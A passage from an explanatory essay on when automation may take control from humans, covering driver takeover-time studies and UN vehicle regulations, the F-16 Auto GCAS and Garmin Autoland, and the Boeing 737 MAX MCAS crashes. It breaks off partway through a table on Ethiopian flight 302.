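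The convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. A later amendment added Article 34 bis, under which an automated driving system satisfies that requirement while it is in use, if it complies with the technical rules and with the national law on operating such vehicles (UK government, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis*, 2021). The article has applied since July 2022 and contains nothing about override. It gives a car that may legally drive itself in one country no right to do so in another.

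The convention therefore no longer settles whether a driver should be able to overrule the car. Regulators have to decide that on safety grounds, and their decision depends largely on how quickly a driver can become fit to drive again.

### How long drivers take

In a well-known early simulator experiment, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013, *Take over!*) had 32 people use a tablet computer while the car drove itself along a motorway. The car then issued a takeover request either 5 or 7 seconds before it would reach an obstacle in its lane. People given 5 seconds decided faster but generally drove worse. A quick reaction is therefore a poor sign of a good takeover, since the driver may only have been in a hurry.

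*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Averages for individual experimental groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been looking at another task, and slower still if they had been holding a device. Response times also varied more in groups with slower averages, so a design that adds a second to the average may add several seconds for the slowest people.

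These group averages hide how slow an individual can be. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to resume driving at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds with nothing else to do, and between 3.2 and 29.0 seconds if they had been reading. They were slow partly because they had no reason to hurry. But a car that issues its request early, as Regulation 157 requires before a motorway exit, also gives drivers the impression that they don't need to hurry.

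*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) combined 51 experiments to examine both the timing and the quality of takeovers. It found that other activities made takeovers worse, particularly activities that use the same resources as driving, such as the eyes and hands. It found only weak evidence that giving drivers less time to take over made their performance worse. Extra information during the takeover, which designers often propose, made no difference in the forms that researchers had tried.

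A takeover time usually ends with the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals. The car travels a long way in the meantime.

| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 95 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (average takeover) | 45 m | 72 m | 98 m |
| 4 seconds (latest escalation) | 67 m | 106 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds (earliest start of the stop) | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
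| 20 seconds | 333 m | 528 m | 722 m |

At 130 km/h, an average driver travels nearly 100 metres before doing anything. Ten seconds is more than three times as long as the average driver takes. It is long enough for most of the groups that Zhang and colleagues analysed, but not for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, whose car would already have been slowing down when they took over.

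Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where people know that a request will come and that a crash will not hurt them. Drivers on real roads may go months without a request. They might respond faster because the danger is real, or more slowly because they have stopped expecting a request. Simulator studies cannot show which effect is larger.

### Holding the wheel and understanding the traffic

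A driver can have both hands on the wheel within two seconds and still not know what is in the next lane. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long it takes to form a picture of the surrounding traffic. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each one was moving. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but this improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

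Speed matters a great deal when a driver is deciding whether to pull out in front of someone. The participants were also only watching, with no wheel to find and no alarm sounding, so drivers in a real takeover may well need longer.

Steering also takes time to recover. In *Transition to manual* (2014), a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before they kept steadily to their lane. At 130 km/h, a car travels well over a kilometre in that time.

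The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload and situation awareness* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers using automation could notice more than they would in manual driving if they had a reason to watch the road. Their awareness got worse when they turned to other tasks, which they tended to do more as the car did more of the driving. This is a serious problem for level 3 cars, because buyers pay to be allowed to do other things while the car drives.

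The attentiveness test in Regulation 157 falls between the two kinds of readiness. It checks the driver's gaze and grip, which are the first two steps in the pattern that Herzberger and colleagues found in successful takeovers. But a driver who grabs the wheel in fright and stares straight ahead would also pass.

The test can also cut short the time a driver has to look around. The car will keep driving for at least 10 seconds after a request, which is about how long people in Lu's experiment needed to work out where the other cars were. But a driver who grips the wheel and looks at the road after three seconds may switch the system off at that moment and lose the other seven. A more cautious driver would look around before touching the wheel, but few people would think to do that with an alarm sounding.

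A longer request would not fix this, because drivers could still end it early. The car might instead keep steering for a few seconds after the driver takes hold, and release control gradually. The regulation permits something similar, called fading steering support, but only after the system has switched off and only to correct the driver's steering. More support of this kind might have helped the drivers who failed in the Aachen experiments. The danger is a control surplus while the driver and the car are both steering.

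### Whether it is safe to stop in the lane

If nobody takes over, Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where doing so reduces risk the most in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder, an emergency bay or the lane it is already in. A car that cannot change lanes by itself must stop in its lane.

Stopping in the lane is easier to defend in a traffic jam than on an open motorway. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 42 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 136 metres from 130 km/h. A driver who is looking at a phone, or who can't see the stationary car behind a lorry until the last moment, may not have 136 metres. That is a good reason to require faster automated cars to be able to change lanes. The 60 km/h limit does not remove the danger for slower ones, because it doesn't apply to the traffic around them, and a jam can clear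 while the automated car is stopped with its hazard lights on.

A car that can change lanes may still not reach the hard shoulder. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, it may change lanes only if that reduces the risk, and normally not in the first three seconds. But the regulation lets it disrupt other drivers slightly more than usual. In an ordinary lane change, the car should not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 m/s², and the gap between them must always be at least one second. In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the braking limit is 3.7 m/s², and a half-second gap is enough if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder.

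Suppose the vehicles in the slower lane are travelling at 100 km/h, and each driver starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the automated car begins to cross over. The gap the car needs is the sum of the distance the other vehicle gains before it brakes, the distance it gains while braking, and the half-second gap that must remain.

gap = 0.4 × d + d² ÷ (2 × 3.7) + 0.5 × v

Here v is the speed of the automated car and d is how much faster the other vehicle is going, both in metres per second. The automated car needs a gap of about 15 metres at 90 km/h, but about 50 metres if it has slowed to 40 km/h. A car that brakes before looking for a gap may be unable to leave its lane in busy traffic. The regulation allows the car to slow down before changing lanes, but suggests doing so to match the speed of the vehicles in the other lane.

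*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) distinguishes stops that the automation plans from stops that happen because it has lost computing power or backup electricity. Both leave a stationary car in the lane, but better software for choosing where to stop can prevent only the planned ones.

A better stopping place can also take longer to reach. Driving on to a car park would be safer than stopping on the motorway if the driver has fallen asleep, but a quick stop and an emergency call may matter more if the driver has had a heart attack. The car usually cannot tell which has happened. Mercedes-Benz designed its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, to brake to a standstill with the hazard lights on, then make an emergency call and unlock the doors for rescuers, which suits at least the more serious case.

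### Level 3 cars in 2026

Few drivers now have the chance to ignore a level 3 takeover request. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 let drivers turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023). heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that it cost 6,000 euros and that BMW decided to leave it out of the revised 7 Series in 2026 because it offered customers limited benefit and demand was low. Mercedes-Benz is shelving Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025.

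S&P Global (2026) attributes the retreat partly to how often the systems switched themselves off, since each time the driver had to stop what they were doing and drive. Frequent handovers are therefore a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, and they are hard to avoid with a system that works only on certain roads, in certain weather and below a certain speed. The retreat also means there will be little evidence from real roads on how often drivers fail to answer a takeover request, or on what happens to the cars that then stop.

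The manufacturers have moved to level 2 systems that do more of the driving but require the driver to watch. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes one that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and can start lane changes itself. It is due in Germany at the end of 2026. The driver must always be ready to take over and is not guaranteed 10 seconds to do so.

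United Nations Regulation 171 covers such driver assistance. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and escalate its warnings if not. If the driver still does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, using a "risk mitigation function". This is a machine-initiated upward shift in the full sense, and a closer match to HAVEit than anything in Regulation 157. The driver is responsible for watching the road and correcting the car until the car takes over the whole task because the driver has stopped doing their part. The car must then rely on sensors and software that the manufacturer designed for a supervised car. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal to amend the rules on the stopping function and the detection of inattentive drivers.

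### The new global rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, including those for cars that need no driver. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain backed them. The version for countries that recognise each other's approvals will become UN Regulation 185 but is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

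The new rules distinguish systems that need a person to take over on request from systems that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a car with the first kind of system must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition.

They leave open what that state should be. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car is expected to end up stationary with its parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space. SAE objected to wording that suggested a lower standard for cars that need no driver. Its proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would require both kinds of system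 to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

This flexibility suits cars with very different abilities, but it makes compliance harder to check than a fixed limit such as 4 m/s² would. The rules' effect will depend largely on how strictly approval authorities judge each manufacturer's evidence.

Regulation 157 will continue alongside the new rules for now. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt from it lane keeping systems already approved under the new regulation, so a manufacturer could choose which rules to follow. The new rules do not cover driver assistance, so the hands-free cars that are replacing level 3 will stay under Regulation 171.

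## Aircraft that take over from a pilot who cannot respond

An automated car can stop and switch on its hazard lights if its driver falls asleep, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A fighter in a steep dive may hit the ground within seconds. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls a diving fighter up and then returns control to the pilot. Garmin's Autoland, for light aircraft and small jets, takes over the whole flight and lands at an airport it selects.

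### Why warnings did not stop the crashes

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, an accident called controlled flight into terrain. Fighter pilots sometimes do this for reasons that airline crews seldom face. A hard turn drives blood away from the brain and can make a pilot faint. Pilots can also lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground getting closer.

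The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012), an article from the service's news agency. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes about half of all F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground.

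The Air Force first tried several warning systems. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain why these did not work well enough. Warnings had to come early enough for the pilot to react and pull up, so they often sounded when nothing was wrong, and pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots who were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious missed them altogether. More training did not prevent the crashes either, and flying experience made no difference to the risk. Rouse's objection applies here in an extreme form, because an unconscious pilot can neither ask for help nor use advice.

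### From a terrain map to a pull-up

Engineers began developing the system in the mid-1980s to protect an experimental F-16 during other tests. The early version used a radar altimeter to measure the distance to the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1992 the developers switched to a stored digital map of terrain heights. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014.

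The software that Griffin and colleagues describe repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It uses satellite navigation to place the aircraft on the map.
2. It selects the ground that matters. This is usually a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft. In a turn, the fan bends into the turn. In a steep dive, the area becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction.
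3. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each. The result is a side view of the ground ahead.
4. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now. The recovery is a roll until the wings are level, then a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
5. It lays this path over the side view of the ground. If the two touch anywhere, the autopilot carries out the recovery.
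6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the autopilot gives control back to the pilot.

The software tests the escape path, so an F-16 can point straight at a mountain without triggering a recovery as long as a pull-up would still clear it. The prediction has to be accurate, because an error of one second in a fast dive can mean 200 metres of height. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a briefing by the NASA manager of the flight tests, lists the inputs to the prediction, which include the aircraft's weight, its thrust, what it is carrying and the short delay before it responds.

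### Why the system waits

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: it must not cause an accident, it must not stop pilots from doing their job, and it must prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might violate either of the first two, the system stays inactive.

That order makes sense because fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. An unexpected pull-up could spoil an attack or put the aircraft in the path of another one. Pilots who experienced this regularly would have good reason to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

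Waiting until the last moment solves most of this problem. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose the aircraft takes one second to roll upright and then follows a circular arc at constant speed over flat ground. The height it loses is roughly:

height = v × sin γ × t + (v² ÷ a) × (1 − cos γ)

Here v is the speed, γ the dive angle, t the time before the pull-up begins, and a the acceleration that bends the path upward. Gravity cancels about one of the 5 g, which leaves about 4 g, or 39 m/s². The table uses a speed of 300 metres per second (about 580 knots). Its last column adds two seconds for a pilot to react to a warning.

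| Angle of dive | Height at which an automatic recovery must start | Height at which a warning must sound |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 240 m | 450 m |
| 45° | 880 m | 1,310 m |
| 70° | 1,790 m | 2,360 m |

A pilot who dives at 45 degrees and plans to start pulling out at 1,100 metres would get a needless warning every time but would never trigger the automatic recovery. By 880 metres, an alert pilot who wanted to survive would already be pulling up. A lack of reaction is strong evidence that the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to act, so the computer doesn't have to monitor the pilot's eyes or pulse.

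The pull-up also has to be hard. In the same dive, a gentler 3 g recovery would have to start at about 1,560 metres, which would interrupt the pilot who planned to pull out at 1,100 metres. But there is a limit to how hard the software may pull. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives three conditions for doing no harm: the recovery must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft, must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, and must let the pilot intervene.

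Acting so late leaves little room for error. In flight tests, crews aimed an F-16 at a peak and waited for the system to pull up. Skoog measured the margin as available reaction time, meaning how long the recovery could be delayed before it was too late. Testers planned to start with at least four seconds, then cut the margin to three, two and finally one and a half, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. The 2010 test programme included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final low-level flight from Edwards Air Force Base to Death Valley and through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada, which tested for unneeded recoveries, or "nuisance fly-ups".

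### What the pilot can still do

During a recovery, the autopilot sometimes has to cancel out the pilot's control inputs, for example if an unconscious pilot is leaning on the stick. But the pilot can end the recovery at any time, according to DefenceTalk.

This is close to the emergency arrangement in the HAVEit car, where the machine may raise the level of automation and the human may lower it. Unlike the HAVEit driver, the F-16 pilot may also raise it. A pilot who is awake but has lost track of which way is up can press a control to start a recovery, using what the developers call the pilot-activated recovery system. This fits the principle that authority should not exceed ability, because a disoriented pilot may well be unable to fly the manoeuvre but able to ask for it.

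Letting a pilot override the autopilot during this recovery seems less risky than letting a driver override a car's automation. The recovery is short, and a pilot who looks up to see the ground rushing closer will probably pull back on the stick, as the autopilot is already doing. A startled driver could turn the wheel in several ways, some of which lead into other traffic.

The system can also disable itself without the pilot's consent. Monitoring software checks the navigation data and other inputs, and blocks an automatic recovery if they seem unreliable. The test, according to Skoog's briefing, is "reasonable certainty" that the manoeuvre will not make the situation worse. A fault in the navigation equipment can therefore remove the protection when the pilot is also more likely to be confused.

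### The student who fainted over Arizona

On 5 May 2016, a foreign student pilot with the call sign Ocho was practising air combat in an F-16 over Arizona. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was flying another F-16. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit reports the account of the flight that both men later gave the test team at Edwards.

| Stage | The student | The instructor and the aircraft |
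|---|---|---|
| The turn | Rolls, starts to pull and follows the instructor's aircraft with his eyes | |
| The faint | Loses consciousness without the tunnel vision that usually warns him | The F-16 heads towards the ground |
| The calls | Does not respond | O'Sullivan says "recover" over the radio several times |
| The recovery | Starts to wake up | Auto GCAS rolls the F-16 upright and begins to pull up |
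| The return | Hears "recover", is confused for about a second, sees the ground and pulls | The F-16 climbs away |

O'Sullivan knew what was happening and repeatedly told the student exactly what to do. No one could have given a better warning, but it could not help until the student was conscious enough to hear it.

Ocho pulled back on the stick as soon as he understood where he was, but the automatic recovery had already begun. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* says that his pull made the recovery sharper than it would have been under automatic control alone. He and the autopilot were briefly flying the aircraft together, which Flemisch and his colleagues would call a control surplus. This did no harm because both were pulling the same way.

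Ocho's second of confusion also matters because an aircraft in the 45-degree dive in the table loses about 210 metres in that time. If he had been alone, he would have had to wake, understand the danger, roll upright and pull up before the height ran out. He might have managed it, but it would not have been safe to rely on that.

### How many pilots it has saved

Official counts of aircraft and pilots saved differ because they date from different years. AFRL reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a rescue in July 2020. A later AFRL summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots (one aircraft had two people on board). The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives the most recent figure, adding three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. The F-22 has a single seat,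 so this would make 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

In 2012 the Air Force expected the system to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet. The system has already saved nearly that many aircraft and more than 10 people.

In some of these rescues, the pilot might have pulled up just in time without Auto GCAS, but there can't be many such cases because the system acts so late. The crash record also suggests that it prevents crashes. The Air Force lost between two and three F-16s a year in collisions with the ground from 1992 to 2004, and Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist, says that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved" the problem for the newer F-16s that carry it. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from this cause.

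Many of the recent crashes involved aircraft without an automatic ground collision avoidance system. One was a Taiwanese F-16V that crashed into the sea in January 2026. Taiwan had approved the system for these jets in 2019, but their analogue flight control computers need new digital parts before they can run the software. According to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, the completion date has slipped from 2026 to the end of 2028. After the crash, Taiwan's air force wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster work.

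The US Navy's Super Hornet fighters also lacked an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). In October 2024, an EA-18G, a version of the Super Hornet, hit the ground near Mount Rainier and killed both crew members, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides*. The Navy has told Congress that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal crashes of these aircraft over two decades. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy was about to start installing the system. Israel has also signed a contract to fit it to its F-16s, the newspaper Maariv reported on 2 December 2026.

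Auto GCAS cannot prevent some other crashes because it can only pull up an aircraft that still flies properly and has good navigation data. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports the loss of an F-16C that had partly lost power.

### Why pilots came to accept it

Joseph Lyons, an Air Force researcher who studies trust in machines, says in the U.S. Air Force's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that Auto GCAS takes full control of the fighter aircraft, "which initially pilots did not really like".

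Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied what led test pilots to trust the system. The pilots wanted it to avoid needless recoveries and to recover the aircraft the way they would have chosen themselves, and training let them check that it worked reliably. Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014) also attribute the trust to closely matching cultures among the engineers and test pilots, and conclude that the design and testing encouraged pilots to trust the system about as much as it deserved.

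Test pilots know the engineers and can watch the system work hundreds of times, but an ordinary squadron pilot may never experience a real recovery. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, therefore interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots over the first year of a longer study. They asked how the pilots' opinions of the system had changed, how well they understood it and what stories they had heard about it. Stories are likely to matter a great deal when direct experience is rare, and Ocho's cockpit video, which the Air Force declassified, is very persuasive.

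These findings fit the experiments by Itoh and his colleagues, in which trust fell when the automation made a mistake and also when it was right but the person disagreed. Acting late reduces both problems, because it leads to fewer false recoveries and because a pilot who is about to hit the ground has little reason to disagree with the automation.

### A button for the passengers

Auto GCAS is designed for a pilot who will soon be able to fly again. If the pilot of a small aircraft has a heart attack, giving control back after a few seconds would be useless. In 2024, the pilot of a King Air C90A died of a cardiac arrest during a flight and a passenger landed the aircraft safely, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026).

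That passenger would have had much less to do with Autoland. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, and that US authorities first certified it in May 2020. On one recent model, the Epic E1000 AX, passengers can reach a control from several places in the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*).

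Passengers thus have the authority to raise the level of automation even though they cannot fly. They can usually tell when a pilot has collapsed, and pressing a button takes no skill. If a nervous passenger pressed it for no reason, a healthy pilot could take back control.

Autoland can also start itself if the pilot has not touched the controls for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure. The inactivity rule resembles the check on drivers in UN Regulation 157. The pressure rule is triggered by an event, so Autoland can take over from a crew that is still able to fly.

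Once active, the software picks a suitable airport, flies the aircraft there and broadcasts its planned actions by radio. It lowers the flaps and landing gear near the runway. After landing, it brakes the aircraft to a stop and shuts down the engines.

### The first real emergency, in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the aircraft's emergency descent mode and Autoland turned on automatically. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely. As of October 2026, this was the only recorded use in a real emergency, according to Daleo, although Garmin had equipped more than 2,500 aircraft.

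AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) includes a full statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, explaining that neither pilot was incapacitated. They watched the system, tried to use the radio and were ready to fly the aircraft themselves if anything went wrong. Early reports had given the impression that the aircraft had rescued pilots who could not fly.

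The operator says the crew left Autoland on because they were in cloud, over mountains and in icing conditions, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also mentions the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The crew could not, for example, keep the automatic descent while taking back the radio and the choice of airport.

Their choice seems sensible. Lack of oxygen can impair pilots before they notice it, so a crew that feels fine after losing cabin pressure may still be impaired. Leaving the automation on protected them in case they were, and they still had about 20 minutes to change their minds. This account comes from the company that employed them, and an investigation could add to it. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes a much shorter official statement from the US aviation regulator,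 the FAA, that the aircraft landed after the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the FAA was investigating.

The landing also revealed a flaw in the system's announcements. Its automatic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, although both pilots were conscious. The sensors had correctly detected the loss of pressure, but that did not prove the pilots were incapacitated. Another pilot in the area heard someone in an oxygen mask report the pressure problem on the emergency frequency, then heard nothing more from him. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, offered it any runway and closed the airport to other traffic.

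None of this caused harm on a Saturday afternoon with an able crew. It could matter more if controllers had to decide how urgently to send an ambulance, or whether they could ask the pilots to do something. A message that reported the loss of pressure without stating the pilots' condition would have been more accurate.

### One danger and one way out

Auto GCAS has an easier task than most machines that take over from people. The ground does not move, the software has a map of it, and climbing nearly always avoids it. The pilot's intention hardly matters, because almost no pilot means to fly into the ground. A car that blocks a lane change has none of these advantages, as Inagaki's example of the petrol tanker shows.

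The direction of the manoeuvre also limits the harm from a mistake. A needless pull-up usually takes an aircraft away from danger, whereas the automation on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading. Auto GCAS acts for only a few seconds, so little has changed by the time a pilot wakes up and takes back control.

Autoland takes much longer and has to deal with weather, other aircraft and a runway that may be in use, but it leaves the aircraft stationary on the ground with its engines off. Nobody has to take over in flight, so the software can complete the landing even if the pilot never recovers. Cars that stop themselves in a motorway lane also end up stationary, but in a worse place, because traffic may still run into them.

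Collisions between fighters in the air are harder to prevent than collisions with the ground, because the other aircraft is moving and its pilot may turn at any moment. Climbing may lead straight into it. Mid-air collisions are the next largest cause of F-16 losses, at about 24 per cent, and AFRL has developed a system that handles both kinds of collision. The aircraft must continually exchange their positions, speeds and heights so that their computers can choose manoeuvres that do not conflict. AFRL showed in 2017 that this worked in flight, but the data link used in the tests was not suitable for regular service.

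## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS took control of part of the aircraft from pilots who were flying by hand. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both crews had the authority to overrule MCAS and did so more than once before they lost control.

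### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX is a version of the older 737 with larger engines. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing's tests showed that the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wings meet the air, and if it gets too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose lift. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall.

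Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column. They can also trim the aircraft, which means tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing. A scale in the cockpit shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17 (fully nose-up). MCAS trims the nose down as the angle of attack rises. The pilot then has to pull harder to raise the nose further, and the extra effort is a clue that a stall is near.

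MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, the flaps up and the angle of attack above a threshold that depended on speed. The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian report, explains that each of the two flight control computers received the reading from the sensor on its own side. The computers alternated running MCAS from one flight to the next, so a single bad sensor could trigger it even if the other was working.

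Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. These figures come from *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a forum post that reproduces a Seattle Times article on the Indonesian investigation. The recorder data from flight 302 fit the higher limit, since the first activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds.

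### How pilots could stop it

On other 737s, pulling the column back, a pilot's most natural reaction to a falling nose, stops any automatic nose-down trim. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on flight 610, explains that Boeing had to disable this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to trim the nose down while the pilot is pulling back.

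Pilots could stop MCAS at once and move the stabiliser back with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS acted again. The designers had assumed that pilots would keep trimming until the aircraft was fully back in balance. A brief press recovered only a little of the lost trim and reset MCAS for another large movement.

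To stop MCAS for good, a pilot had to disconnect the trim motor with the cutout switches next to the thrust levers. This also disabled the electric trim switches on the control wheel, so the crew had to undo MCAS's changes to the stabiliser by turning the trim wheel by hand, about 15 turns for each degree.

### Lion Air 610

The fault on flight 610 came from a repair. After several days of problems with the captain's speed and altitude displays, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October. From then on, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. KNKT found that the engineer had not recorded the readings from the installation test, and that photographs later offered as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft.

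The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning (all times here are UTC, seven hours behind Jakarta). As the nose wheel lifted off at 23:20:35, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and kept going for most of the flight. Within 40 seconds, alerts appeared because the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer took more than three minutes to find the checklist.

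The flaps finished retracting at 23:22:33, and the automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to come out again and trimmed the nose up. Extending the flaps kept MCAS off for about two minutes, though the crew apparently did not realise this. The flaps began to retract again at 23:25:13, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed as soon as they were up.

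In the next five minutes, MCAS acted 21 times. Each time, the captain trimmed the nose back up, usually for three to seven seconds, and the stabiliser mostly stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units. The first officer was reading the unreliable airspeed checklist aloud and answering the controller's frequent heading changes. The checklist was a reasonable response to the alerts, but it did not deal with the trim.

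At 23:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take control. The stabiliser was soon at 5.4 units.

| MCAS starts | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabiliser position | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 3.4 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
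| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 before he trimmed | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ended | | | |

The first officer trimmed for a total of 10 seconds, compared with 23 seconds of automatic trim in the first four activations. He was pulling hard on the control column, which would have stopped the nose-down trim on another 737 model. KNKT's timeline of the handover has no record of the captain saying how much he had been trimming. The captain was talking to the controller and at one point used the wrong flight number. When the first officer told him that the aircraft was flying down, the captain replied that it was OK, and the recording ended 18 seconds later.

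### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Ethiopian crew had more information about the danger. In November 2018, the FAA had ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. The change included a description of the repeated nose-down trim and an instruction to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The crew used the switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted.

| Time (UTC) | The automation | The crew |
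|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor fails and the stick shaker starts | |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages for 32 seconds, then disconnects | Had tried twice before to engage it |
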